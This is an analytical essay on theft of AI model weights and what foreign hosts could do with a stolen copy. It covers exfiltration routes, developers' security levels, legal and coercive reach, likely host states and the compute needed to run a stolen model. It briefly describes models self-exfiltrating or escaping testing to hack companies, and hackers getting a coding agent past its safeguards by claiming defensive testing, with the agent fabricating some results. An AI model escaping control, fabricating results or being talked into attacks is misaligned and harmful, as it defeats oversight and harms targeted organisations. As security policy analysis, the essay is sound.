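# Stolen AI models run abroad: foreign hosts, export controls and sanctions

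## Stolen models, hosts and what being out of reach means

A stolen AI model is a copy of a model's weights taken without the permission of the company that trained the model. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the code that runs them they make up the working model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, uses the word for every learnable parameter that comes out of training. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, which is a lot of data to move out of a company unnoticed but still fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough suitable computers can run the model in any country, and the developer may never find out.

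The host is the state, company or group that supplies those computers, whether or not it knows what is running on them. A cloud company that rents servers to a thief using a false name is as much a host as a ministry that ordered the theft.

Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference, and it costs very little compared with training. RAND cited figures, now old, of $78 million for the reported cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (pieces of words) processed in use. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the research and development behind a set of weights in the billions of dollars. A thief avoids that expense and pays only for inference. According to RAND, besides computing power, the thief needs only the model's architecture, meaning the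 layout of the network. Companies find the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

When someone steals a model's weights by copying them, the developer still has the weights and may not know that anything happened. The owner of a stolen machine tool, by contrast, notices that it is missing and can hope to get it back. Even if the police find the drive holding the stolen weights, returning it does not reverse the theft, because nobody can show that it held the only copy.

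The developer also loses the ability to turn the model off. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required licences before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate its foreign users from its domestic ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. It could do that because all of those users depended on a service that Anthropic controlled, whereas a copy of the weights on somebody else's machines would have kept running.

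### How a model's abilities end up abroad

Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights from the systems of whoever holds them. The obvious way is to break in from outside. RAND listed 38 methods an attacker could use, in nine categories that range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to wiretaps, armed break-ins and military takeover. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against other targets, and some are cheap. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device cost $180.

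Insiders have fewer defenses to get past than outside attackers. An employee or contractor who already has access can copy the weights for money, under threat, or because a foreign intelligence service arranged the job. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but disagreed about how to reduce it. Some thought weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

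A leak may be accidental, as when somebody leaves a storage folder open to the internet, or deliberate. A deliberate leak differs from an insider's theft in who receives the file. A spy delivers it to one client, who will probably guard it about as closely as the developer did, while a leaker makes it available to everyone, which removes any limit on the number of possible hosts.

In self-exfiltration, the model copies its own weights out of its developer's systems, without a human thief. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic models that escaped internal testing and hacked companies, but a model can do that without copying its weights anywhere.

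Distillation differs from the other cases because nobody takes the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with more than 100 contributing experts, defines it as training in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". The distiller sends the teacher many questions, collects the answers, and trains another model on them. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported that US security agencies had accused China-based companies of distilling American models that year.

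RAND counts distillation among its 38 methods because its subject covers the "mimicry" of weights as well as their theft. That makes sense for a security team, which has to worry about every way of losing an advantage, but it is less helpful for thinking about hosts. Distillation is not theft of weights, though it may break a contract and governments may want to stop it. A distiller has to pay for a training run and ends up with a different set of weights, which approximates the original to some degree. The distiller's questions also pass through the developer's own systems, so the developer has a chance to spot the pattern and close the accounts. Someone who has the actual weights needs no further contact with the developer.

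Open-weight release is not theft either, because the owner agreed to it. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, distinguishes closed models, which people can use only through interfaces that the developer controls, from open ones, whose weights anyone may download, run, inspect and fine-tune (train further for their own purposes). In July 2026, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. As with a stolen model, the developer cannot recall copies of an open one. RAND therefore saw no value in securing particular copies of a model once its weights are public.

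### The public record of leaks and thefts

RAND counted one certain case by 2024, and arguably a second, in which a leading model leaked and could not be recalled. It cited press reports on Meta's LLaMA and on a model from the French company Mistral.

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. In early March someone posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. The Mistral model appeared in January 2024 under the name Miqu on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed it was his company's and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

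Both files seem to have come from outsiders whom the developers had trusted with a copy, and neither case involved a break-in at the developer. Even the best-guarded data centre does not prevent that kind of leak. Neither model was a leading laboratory's closely held flagship, and Meta had been giving LLaMA to academics. The two cases are therefore good evidence that a leaked model stays leaked, but rather poor evidence of how easily a spy could get into a company that keeps its weights to itself.

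The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. As of early December 2026, there is still no publicly confirmed theft of the leading closed models' weights.

The empty record is not very reassuring. RAND's interviewees from the national security world said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. Most hacking campaigns by capable, persistent groups run for years before anyone discovers them, according to the same report. Theft of weights is also hard to detect because the victim still has them, and a company that did find out would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. An empty record is roughly what we would expect whether nobody had succeeded or one or two states had succeeded and were being careful about it.

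### How well developers guard their weights

The record of past thefts is inconclusive, so the state of the defences is the better guide to how likely a theft is. Most people now use the scale from RAND's 2024 report, which has five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker that a system could probably stop. RAND also listed the minimum measures it thought each level would need, and each level includes the measures of those below it.

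| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Access controls, access logs, encryption where practicable |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, logs of all sensitive interactions, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
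| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, chips that protect weights while in use, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

A level 4 system has to withstand the kind of operation that a leading cyber power can mount more than a hundred times a year, while a level 5 system has to withstand the handful of operations that such a state cares about most. In 2024 RAND judged level 5 "currently not possible" and thought some of the necessary measures might take around five years to develop and deploy. Its experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. One view was that the level 3 measures would already stop every attacker, and another was that no system could ever seriously hinder a determined top state.

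Two years later the leading developers appear to be at about the middle of the scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises the same report as putting them below it. The sources are anonymous, and RAND offered its levels as a rough aid to calibration and expressly not as a compliance regime, so "level 3" here is someone's judgement. It is still the best public indication available. Level 3 does not aim to stop state agencies. It is also the lowest level that deals with insiders, so a company just short of it has incomplete defences against its own staff as well.

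Written targets are somewhat higher than this. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security between RAND's levels 2 and 4, depending on what a model can do. AI Lab Watch, a blog critical of the companies, notes that level 4 applies only once AI has more or less taken over AI research from humans, and sees no reason to find the plans credible. Recommending a level also doesn't mean the company has reached it. A draft specification for level 5, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), aims to have that protection in place by 2028 or 2029. It begins with buildings, hardware and staffing because those take years to plan.

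The companies are recruiting from the American intelligence services to counter state espionage, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that at the end of November Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to work on safety and security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. These steps won't move a company from level 3 to level 4 within weeks, because level 4 requires new hardware around the weights and perhaps a different data centre design. A determined state that tries to get a copy in the next year or two therefore has a fair chance of succeeding, so it makes sense to ask what anyone could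 do about the copy afterwards.

### Three senses of "out of reach"

People say that a stolen model is "out of reach" as if that were a single condition, but it covers at least three.

A developer has technical reach over a model that it serves itself, because it can read the logs, update the model, block dangerous requests and shut the model down. A court or regulator has legal reach if it has jurisdiction over the host and can enforce an order against it. Coercive reach means being able to put pressure on the host that it has to heed, whatever the law says, such as the loss of trade, money or the data centre itself.

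The developer loses technical reach as soon as the model is copied. The host can leave out the developer's filters and fine-tune the weights until the model stops refusing requests. The copy also gets no further improvements from the developer, so it slowly falls behind. This is true of every stolen copy, wherever it runs, so hosts can differ only in the other two senses of reach. Four hypothetical cases show these differences.

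Suppose first that the thief rents servers in an allied country, say from a Dutch data-centre company that does not know what its customer is doing. The developer cannot shut the copy down, but the company can, and a Dutch court can order it to. The company would probably act without an order. Such a copy is out of reach only until someone finds it, though the thief may well have another.

An American court cannot enforce an order against a Chinese state laboratory that holds a copy of a stolen model, even if everyone knows where the laboratory is. American prosecutors can charge the people involved, and a charge may restrict their travel. China's own courts have power over the laboratory in principle, but the state that would have to enforce their orders is itself the host.

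Other states can certainly try to coerce China, which has trade and access to technology to lose. Whether Beijing would have to give in depends on how much the model is worth to China and how much the other states are willing to lose themselves. Gekker and colleagues observe that the United States has never said what it would do about a theft of weights, so a foreign government may reasonably conclude that the risk is acceptable. They also note that US agencies generally work out who was behind a major cyber operation but find it harder to prove this in public, which makes it easier for the accused state to deny involvement.

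Russian police and courts have full power over a criminal group in Russia. The developer and its government have almost none, and Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens. Outsiders therefore mostly have to work through the Russian government, which may not want to act. The group is more exposed than a state would be in one respect, because it has to get its computing power from somewhere. If it rents servers abroad, courts in that country have power over the copy of the model.

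The last case is a public file-sharing network, which is where LLaMA ended up. The definition fits less well here because it assumes a host, and there may now be thousands of hosts or none in particular. Each computer on the network passes pieces of the file to the others, so there is no central machine for a court to shut down. A California judge can exercise full legal power over every downloader in the state without making the model any harder to get. Almost the only remaining limit on who can use such a model is the hardware needed to run it.

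## Who would host a stolen model, and what they would gain

Someone who steals a model to use it needs a host. Hosts differ in how much they know about the copy and in who could make them stop running it.

### Four kinds of host

The most obvious host is a state whose own agencies stole the model and now run it.

A government may also tolerate a group on its soil that has a stolen model. The government did not order the theft and may gain nothing from it, but it knows about the group, or could easily find out, and leaves it alone. This differs from theft by the state in who gives the orders. Outsiders find that hard to establish, since a government that protects criminals can also ask them for favours. In 2019, for instance, the US Treasury alleged that the leader of Evil Corp, a Russian hacking group, had also been working for the FSB, Russia's security service.

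A company might run a stolen model to improve its products or to help its engineers build its next model. If its government knows and approves, the company is for most purposes a state host. If the government doesn't know, it may be angry when it finds out, and it can shut the operation down far more easily than any foreigner could. A Chinese company would be difficult to classify. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support intelligence work, so a company could hardly refuse a request, but that does not mean officials know what every company keeps on its servers. A company also tends to have foreign customers and investors, which makes it easier to hurt than a ministry.

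A cloud provider may also be an unwitting host, like the Dutch data-centre company imagined earlier. Many honest customers run private models on rented machines, and providers do not normally inspect what their customers run. Investigators can test whether a provider is really unwitting by informing it and seeing what it does. If it keeps the customer after seeing good evidence, it has become a knowing host.

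A single copy can involve more than one of these. For example, a North Korean team might rent servers in Malaysia through a front company in China. The Malaysian provider would be innocent, the Chinese government may be tolerating the operation, and North Korea would own none of the hardware.

### Where "rogue state" comes from

Discussions of stolen models often skip these distinctions and talk about "rogue states", an American phrase that predates the technology. Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, gave the idea its best-known form in *Confronting Backlash States* (Lake, 1994). He argued that a few regimes (Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya) were resisting a worldwide trend towards democracy and free markets, and that the United States had to contain and eventually transform them.

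Officials used "rogue", "outlaw" and "backlash" almost interchangeably, according to American Foreign Relations' *Post–cold War Policy*, and President Reagan complained of "outlaw states" in 1985. Frakes's doctoral dissertation, *Rogue States*, traces the idea from the early Reagan years to the aftermath of the Gulf War, when American officials needed something to replace the Soviet threat as an organising principle. The Hoover Institution dates the first official use of "rogue state" to a speech Clinton gave in Brussels about missiles from Iran and Libya.

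Critics objected that the "rogue state" label reflected the interests of whoever used it. The Wilson Center's *"Rogue States" Approach Is Counterproductive* summarises a book by Robert Litwak, a former official on Clinton's National Security Council. Litwak argued that Cuba was on the list because Cuban-American voters wanted it there, even though it was neither developing weapons of mass destruction nor supporting terrorism. Pakistan and Syria had links to terrorism, but he said they were left off because Washington needed their help. MERIP's *The Rise and Fall of the Rogue Doctrine* (1998) argued that the supposed threat helped the Pentagon defend its budget successfully, because it required an American military big enough to fight two wars on the scale of Desert Storm at once.

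O'Sullivan (2000), in *Replacing the Rogue Rhetoric*, granted that the five governments shared some bad behaviour, including the pursuit of weapons of mass destruction and support for terrorism. But the term never had objective criteria, and it implied that the countries were beyond rehabilitation, which left punishment as the only policy. The State Department switched to "states of concern" in June 2000. Bowen (2000), in *Rogue States*, called the change "welcome and overdue", although the department's spokesman said it did not signal a dramatic shift in policy. American politicians and commentators still used the old term, and have since applied it to Venezuela, Russia and China.

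Lake's list is a poor guide to who might host a stolen model. It left out China and Russia, which are probably the two states best able to steal one, and Pakistan, which by then had spent nearly two decades enriching uranium with stolen designs. O'Sullivan suggested applying such labels to behaviour rather than to regimes, and that works better here. Outsiders can at least try to find out whether a government steals models, shelters people who do, or refuses to act on good evidence.

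### North Korea, Iran, Russia and China

North Korea mainly wants money. The FBI blamed it for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, and a model that is good at hacking would help it steal more. Thousands of North Koreans also work remotely for foreign technology companies under false names, which gives it an unusual way into those companies. But it lacks computers. Foreign governments have little left to threaten it with after two decades of UN sanctions, so effective pressure would have to come from China, which accounts for more than nine-tenths of its recorded trade.

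Iran's motive would be closer to that of an ordinary military power with stronger enemies. Cyber operations are one of its few ways to hit back at a distance. In 2012 hackers whom American officials linked to Iran wiped some 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. A capable model would also help its security services sift through Iranians' messages to each other. Iran has competent hackers but poor access to advanced chips. It is also the most exposed of the four to military attack, since Israel and the United States showed in June 2025 that they were willing to bomb its most valuable facilities.

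Russia has highly skilled hackers. In 2020, its foreign intelligence service got into nine US federal agencies and about a hundred companies by tampering with updates to SolarWinds software. Russian companies build their own language models, but these are well behind the American and Chinese ones, so a stolen model would help Russia considerably in the war in Ukraine and in espionage. Western governments have already used most of their economic measures against Russia since 2022, and its nuclear arsenal makes an attack on a Russian data centre very hard to imagine. However, Russia depends on China for electronics.

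Unlike the others, China could use everything it stole. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China hold about ninety per cent of the world's frontier computing power. China has the data centres to run an unreleased American model and many researchers who would know how to use it. It has the least need of an ordinary model, since its companies already make the best open-weight ones. Because it trades so much, it is also in theory the most exposed to economic pressure, but it can retaliate. When it restricted exports of rare-earth metals in 2025, the US government ended up negotiating a truce.

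### What theft adds to what anyone can get

It is natural to assume that a host would gain enormously from a stolen model. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The stolen model is much better than anything the host could download, rent or build.
2. It is better at something the host actually wants to do.
3. The host has enough computers to run it on a useful scale.
4. The lead lasts long enough to be of use.
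5. The host does not lose more by getting caught than it gains.

The premise about computers is doubtful for every state except China. The other premises depend largely on the alternatives to a stolen model. Hacking is the best test case for those premises, because all four states want to do it and governments have measured how good the models are at it.

In July 2026 the official testing bodies of Britain and the United States, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets towards turning each one into a working attack. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker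 run any code on the victim's machine. The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the leading American models' average on ExploitBench.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
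| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest models |

A hacking unit that stole a closed model that summer would have gained roughly the difference between the two columns, which is substantial. The free model could not produce any attacks of the most serious kind, while the closed models did so about half the time.

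Woodward and Rogoyski caution that the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison doesn't reflect the models customers get. That makes it a better comparison for judging theft, because a thief would also run the model without those safeguards. The more important caveats are that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that its designers had built in a path for the attack, as UK AISI and CAISI note. The free model also completed the whole attack once, so even in July anyone could download a model capable of breaking into a small, badly defended network unaided.

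By December the free alternative had improved a lot. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's next model with a tightly restricted Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. The two did about equally well, and neither completed the hardest network. Moonshot had published the weights in November, so a thief who took Mythos 5 in June would have had about five months before anybody with enough hardware could get similar results from a free model. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) adds that each successful attack cost about $42 to run and that the model refused none of the tasks.

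Free models may still lack particular skills. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before release. A stolen American model would still have that ability. The difference matters more to Pyongyang than to Beijing, which could presumably ask Moonshot for the earlier version.

Developers could also stop releasing free models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that American officials were threatening Chinese developers with sanctions while Beijing was considering its own export limits. Uren expected the flow of powerful open models to end. The November release shows that it had not ended by then. If it does end, theft will become much more attractive to every state that cannot train a leading model.

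Attackers can also rent access to a model instead of stealing its weights. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's commercial coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. The hackers told the model that it was doing defensive security tests, and it carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and the hackers had to check the model's work because it sometimes made up results. Anthropic could see how the group was using the model, and it detected the campaign that September and later made it public. It could not have monitored the hackers this way if they had been running a stolen or downloaded copy.

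Stealing a model seems most likely to bring a large advantage when the developer has not released it, because nobody can download or rent it. Anthropic and OpenAI use such models in their own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the finding as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the increase probably due to AI. The estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

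The speed-up at Anthropic also depends on its researchers, its internal tools and a great deal of computing power for experiments. None of these are in the weights, so a rival laboratory that stole the model would not automatically get the same speed-up. A good Chinese laboratory has its own versions of these things and might gain a lot. I would expect North Korea to get almost no speed-up.

### How quickly a stolen copy loses its value

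How fast a stolen copy falls behind depends on how fast the newest models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled human would take to do it, and most of the tasks involve software. For the best models, that length doubles about every 3.6 months.

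If a copy was level with the best models when the thief took it, then after *t* months the best models can handle tasks 2^(*t*/3.6) times as long as the copy can. The copy can handle tasks half as long as theirs after 3.6 months, a bit under a third as long after six months, and about a tenth as long after a year.

A stolen model works as well after a year as it did at first, so a security ministry can keep using it to read intercepted messages. It loses value when its host is competing with someone who has newer models. A hacker is in that position, because a network's defenders can use the latest models to find and repair the flaws that an older one would exploit. So is a laboratory racing to build the next model, unless the stolen model speeds up its research so much that the laboratory no longer needs the copy.

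For a host without its own AI industry, the time free models take to catch up matters more. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In December AISI said that the gap had broadly held. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gets a slightly longer figure using a different index. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the stolen model can take on tasks about two to four times as long as the free ones can. This conversion is rough, because hacking and ordinary software work may not improve at the same pace. The host would keep its advantage for about half a year, or somewhat longer if it stole the model before release.

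A spy who remains inside a company can keep the stolen copy up to date by taking each new model as it appears, but only as long as the company does not know about him.

### Secret use, sale and publication

The main reason for a state to keep a theft quiet is to preserve its chance of stealing more models. Once a developer learns that someone has copied its weights, it will look for the way in and close it, and its competitors will check their own systems, so the state may have trouble getting another model. Secrecy also keeps the model out of rivals' hands and avoids retaliation. But it limits how widely the state can use the model, because a leak becomes more likely as more officials and contractors have access, and outsiders may recognise the model from its output.

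Selling access looks like a poor business. Legitimate customers can buy a newer and better model from the developer, so the buyers would mostly be people the developer turns away. They can already download models that refuse very little and are cheap to run. In AISI's tests, a full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest was also the weakest. A seller of stolen access could therefore charge only for a few months' lead over these models, and any customer might inform on the seller. Selling the file to another government might bring in more, but the seller would lose control of the secret and could probably do it only once or twice, since any buyer can resell.

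Publishing the model gives up the advantage altogether. It might still appeal to an activist who thinks all models should be free, or to a state that cannot run the model itself and wants to damage an American company. Something similar happened in 2016 and 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency. Many analysts suspected Russian intelligence, though nobody has publicly proved it. North Korean hackers soon built one of the tools into the WannaCry attack, and Russian military hackers built it into NotPetya, which spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets and damaged Russian companies too. So a state that stole a model would usually want to keep its copy secret, but I would not rely on that, particularly once the model is a year old and the thief has lost its access anyway.

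### A. Q. Khan's centrifuges

In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a company that enriches uranium for British, Dutch and German reactors. He had access to designs for its centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the isotope needed for a bomb. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copies of the designs and a list of suppliers. Pakistan built an enrichment plant and, in 1998, tested nuclear weapons. From the late 1980s Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

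Pakistan got away with it largely because other states wanted something from it. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over the enrichment programme, then resumed it two years later because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. The selling eventually brought Khan down. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Two months later Libya gave up its weapons programme and told investigators where it had bought everything. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day, and the government never let foreign investigators question him.

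Whoever hosts stolen weights could hope for the same protection from a government with something to trade, and would run the same risk from their own buyers. But Khan took home only drawings. Pakistan needed years of work, special steel and many foreign parts to turn them into machines, which gave other governments plenty of chances to notice and interfere. Weights are already the finished product, so a host with the computers can be using the model within days, with no shipment for other governments to stop.

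A stolen model would also lose its value much faster than a stolen centrifuge design. Iran was still running centrifuges descended from Khan's stolen design in the 2020s, about half a century after he took it. Khan could therefore build a sales network over fifteen years, whereas someone selling a stolen model would have to find all his customers within months.

### Russian tolerance of ransomware

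Ransomware gangs break into computers, encrypt the files and demand payment to unlock them. Many of the largest have worked from Russia, and their software often checks for Russian-language settings and skips machines that have them. The Russian authorities have mostly left the gangs alone as long as their victims are abroad. In May 2024 American prosecutors charged Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, with running the LockBit gang, and the State Department offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest. The reward suggests that the Russian police were unwilling to arrest him.

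Russian authorities can act against ransomware gangs when the government wants them to, which has depended on what it wants from the United States at the time. After the DarkSide gang's attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, in May 2021, President Biden pressed Vladimir Putin about ransomware. The following January, the FSB raided 25 addresses and detained alleged members of another gang, REvil, saying the United States had requested it. Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later, and the cooperation stopped.

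A group with a stolen model might be tolerated in the same way as a ransomware gang. It could use the model for months without announcing itself, whereas a gang has to contact its victims to get paid. But a gang can work from ordinary computers, while a leading model needs a lot of expensive chips, which are scarce in Russia. A group that had gathered enough of them would find it hard to stay unnoticed by its own government.

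The Russian state has little use for a gang's encryption software, but it would want a leading American model. It could ask the group for a copy rather than seize the model. A government that at first only tolerated the thieves would therefore probably soon be running the model itself.

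## What it takes to run a stolen model

The leading American companies mostly keep the size of their models secret, so outsiders cannot know exactly what a thief would need to run one. Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, is a reasonable stand-in because many engineers have written about trying to run it. A closed model could easily be several times larger or smaller, and the figures below would then change roughly in proportion.

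### Memory for the weights

AI chips, also called accelerators, work fast only on numbers that are in their own memory. Moonshot stores most of K3's weights at 4 bits each, or half a byte, so 2.8 trillion of them take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for leading developers in 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a host would need at least 18 H100s just to load the weights.

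The real file is somewhat larger. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, downloaded K3 and measured it at 1,561 gigabytes, which takes 20 H100s. Part of the difference arises because Moonshot kept some components, such as the attention layers, at higher precision (SemiAnalysis, *Kimi K3*). Figures in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) imply that about 55 billion parameters are stored at 16 bits, which adds some 80 gigabytes. Most of the rest comes from the scaling factor that the 4-bit format stores with every 32 weights.

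Twenty H100s have 1,600 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves only 39 after loading K3. The model also needs working memory for each conversation. According to *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) by LMSYS, the group behind a free program for running language models, K3 needs about 0.43 gigabytes per conversation plus 27 kilobytes for each token in it. An agent, meaning a copy of the model that works through a task using tools, can easily accumulate 100,000 tokens of history, which would require about 3.1 gigabytes in total. The remaining 39 gigabytes would hold about 12 agents, but the actual number is lower because the serving software also needs memory.

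With 32 H100s, the free memory rises to about 1,000 gigabytes, enough for about 320 agents if the software doesn't keep duplicates of their histories on several chips. So 60 per cent more chips gives about 25 times as much room. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s in July 2026. It rented out the set for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year, and the model was answering questions eleven minutes after the engineers started the software.

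Newer chips have more memory, so a host needs fewer of them. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, another free serving program, notes that the model barely fits on a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more chips to run the model efficiently, but a host who only wants it to work can use far fewer.

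### From operations to agents

For each token it processes, a language model performs about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, per active parameter, meaning each parameter it uses for that token. K3 divides most of its weights into 896 groups called experts and uses 16 of them for each token, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the technical summary published with the weights. Each token therefore takes about 2 × 104 billion, or 208 billion, operations.

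An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Chips spend a lot of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes that the host gets 30 per cent of that maximum, or 3 × 10^14. At 208 billion operations per token, that is about 1,440 tokens per second for each chip.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists the speed of K3's public service as about 33 tokens per second. At that speed, one chip could in theory serve 44 agents. The table compares this with a rate based on a test by LMSYS, which replayed real coding sessions on eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. With 48 agents working at once, the chips generated 541 tokens per second in total, or 68 per chip, which is enough for about two agents per chip at the public service's speed.

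| Chips | Tokens per second, in theory | Agents, in theory | Agents, at the measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29,000 | 870 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 million | 44,000 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 144 million | 4.4 million | 200,000 |

The measured rate is about a twentieth of the theoretical one, even though a GB300 is a much faster chip than an H100. The main reason is that a chip has to fetch the weights from its memory before it can calculate with them. For a single agent, the chips have to read about 136 gigabytes of K3's active weights for every token. Twenty H100s can read about 67,000 gigabytes per second, so they could write at most about 490 tokens per second for that agent, although their processors could do the calculations for 29,000.

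Serving many agents together helps because the chips can fetch a weight once and use it for all of them. But different agents use different experts, so with enough agents the chips read nearly all 1,561 gigabytes at each step. They can do this about 43 times a second, and each step gives every agent one token. The host would therefore need to run about 670 agents at once to keep the processors fully busy, but twenty H100s have enough working memory for only a dozen.

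Agents also read much more than they write. Every file or web page an agent opens has to go through the model, at the same two operations per active parameter. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* why this is difficult for a model built like K3. Some of its attention layers can be computed in two ways, but when a long new document is added to a long history, one way uses too much memory and the other can take up to 3.4 times as many operations.

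A host can process more text per chip if it accepts slower AI agents. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* reports that each chip handled 6,234 tokens per second when every user got 30 tokens per second, but only 1,247 when every user got 150. These totals seem to include a lot of text that the model had already read and stored, so they are not comparable with LMSYS's 68. The trade-off still suits a spy agency that can leave its agents running overnight. A large, well-run service would probably manage several times the measured rate in the table, but far less than the theoretical rate.

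### Why training takes so much more

Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter per token, because the computer also has to work backwards through the network to find out how to change each weight. Training covers trillions of tokens. Suppose a leading model took 10^26 operations, which is probably too low for the newest ones. A single chip running at 3 × 10^14 operations per second would need about 10,600 years.

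Repeating the training run would take a host about 530 years with 20 chips, more than ten years with 1,000 chips, and 39 days with 100,000 chips. If the host used the same 10^26 operations to run K3 instead, it would get about 480 trillion tokens, enough in theory to run 460,000 agents continuously for a year.

Some useful models take less computing power to train. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on K3's predecessor, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. That works out to 3 × 10^24 operations, or a bit over 300 chip-years, so a thousand chips could do it in under four months. A country with a few thousand chips could train a model like K2 if it had the people and the data. This estimate covers only the final run, and developers also use a lot of computing power on experiments and failed attempts.

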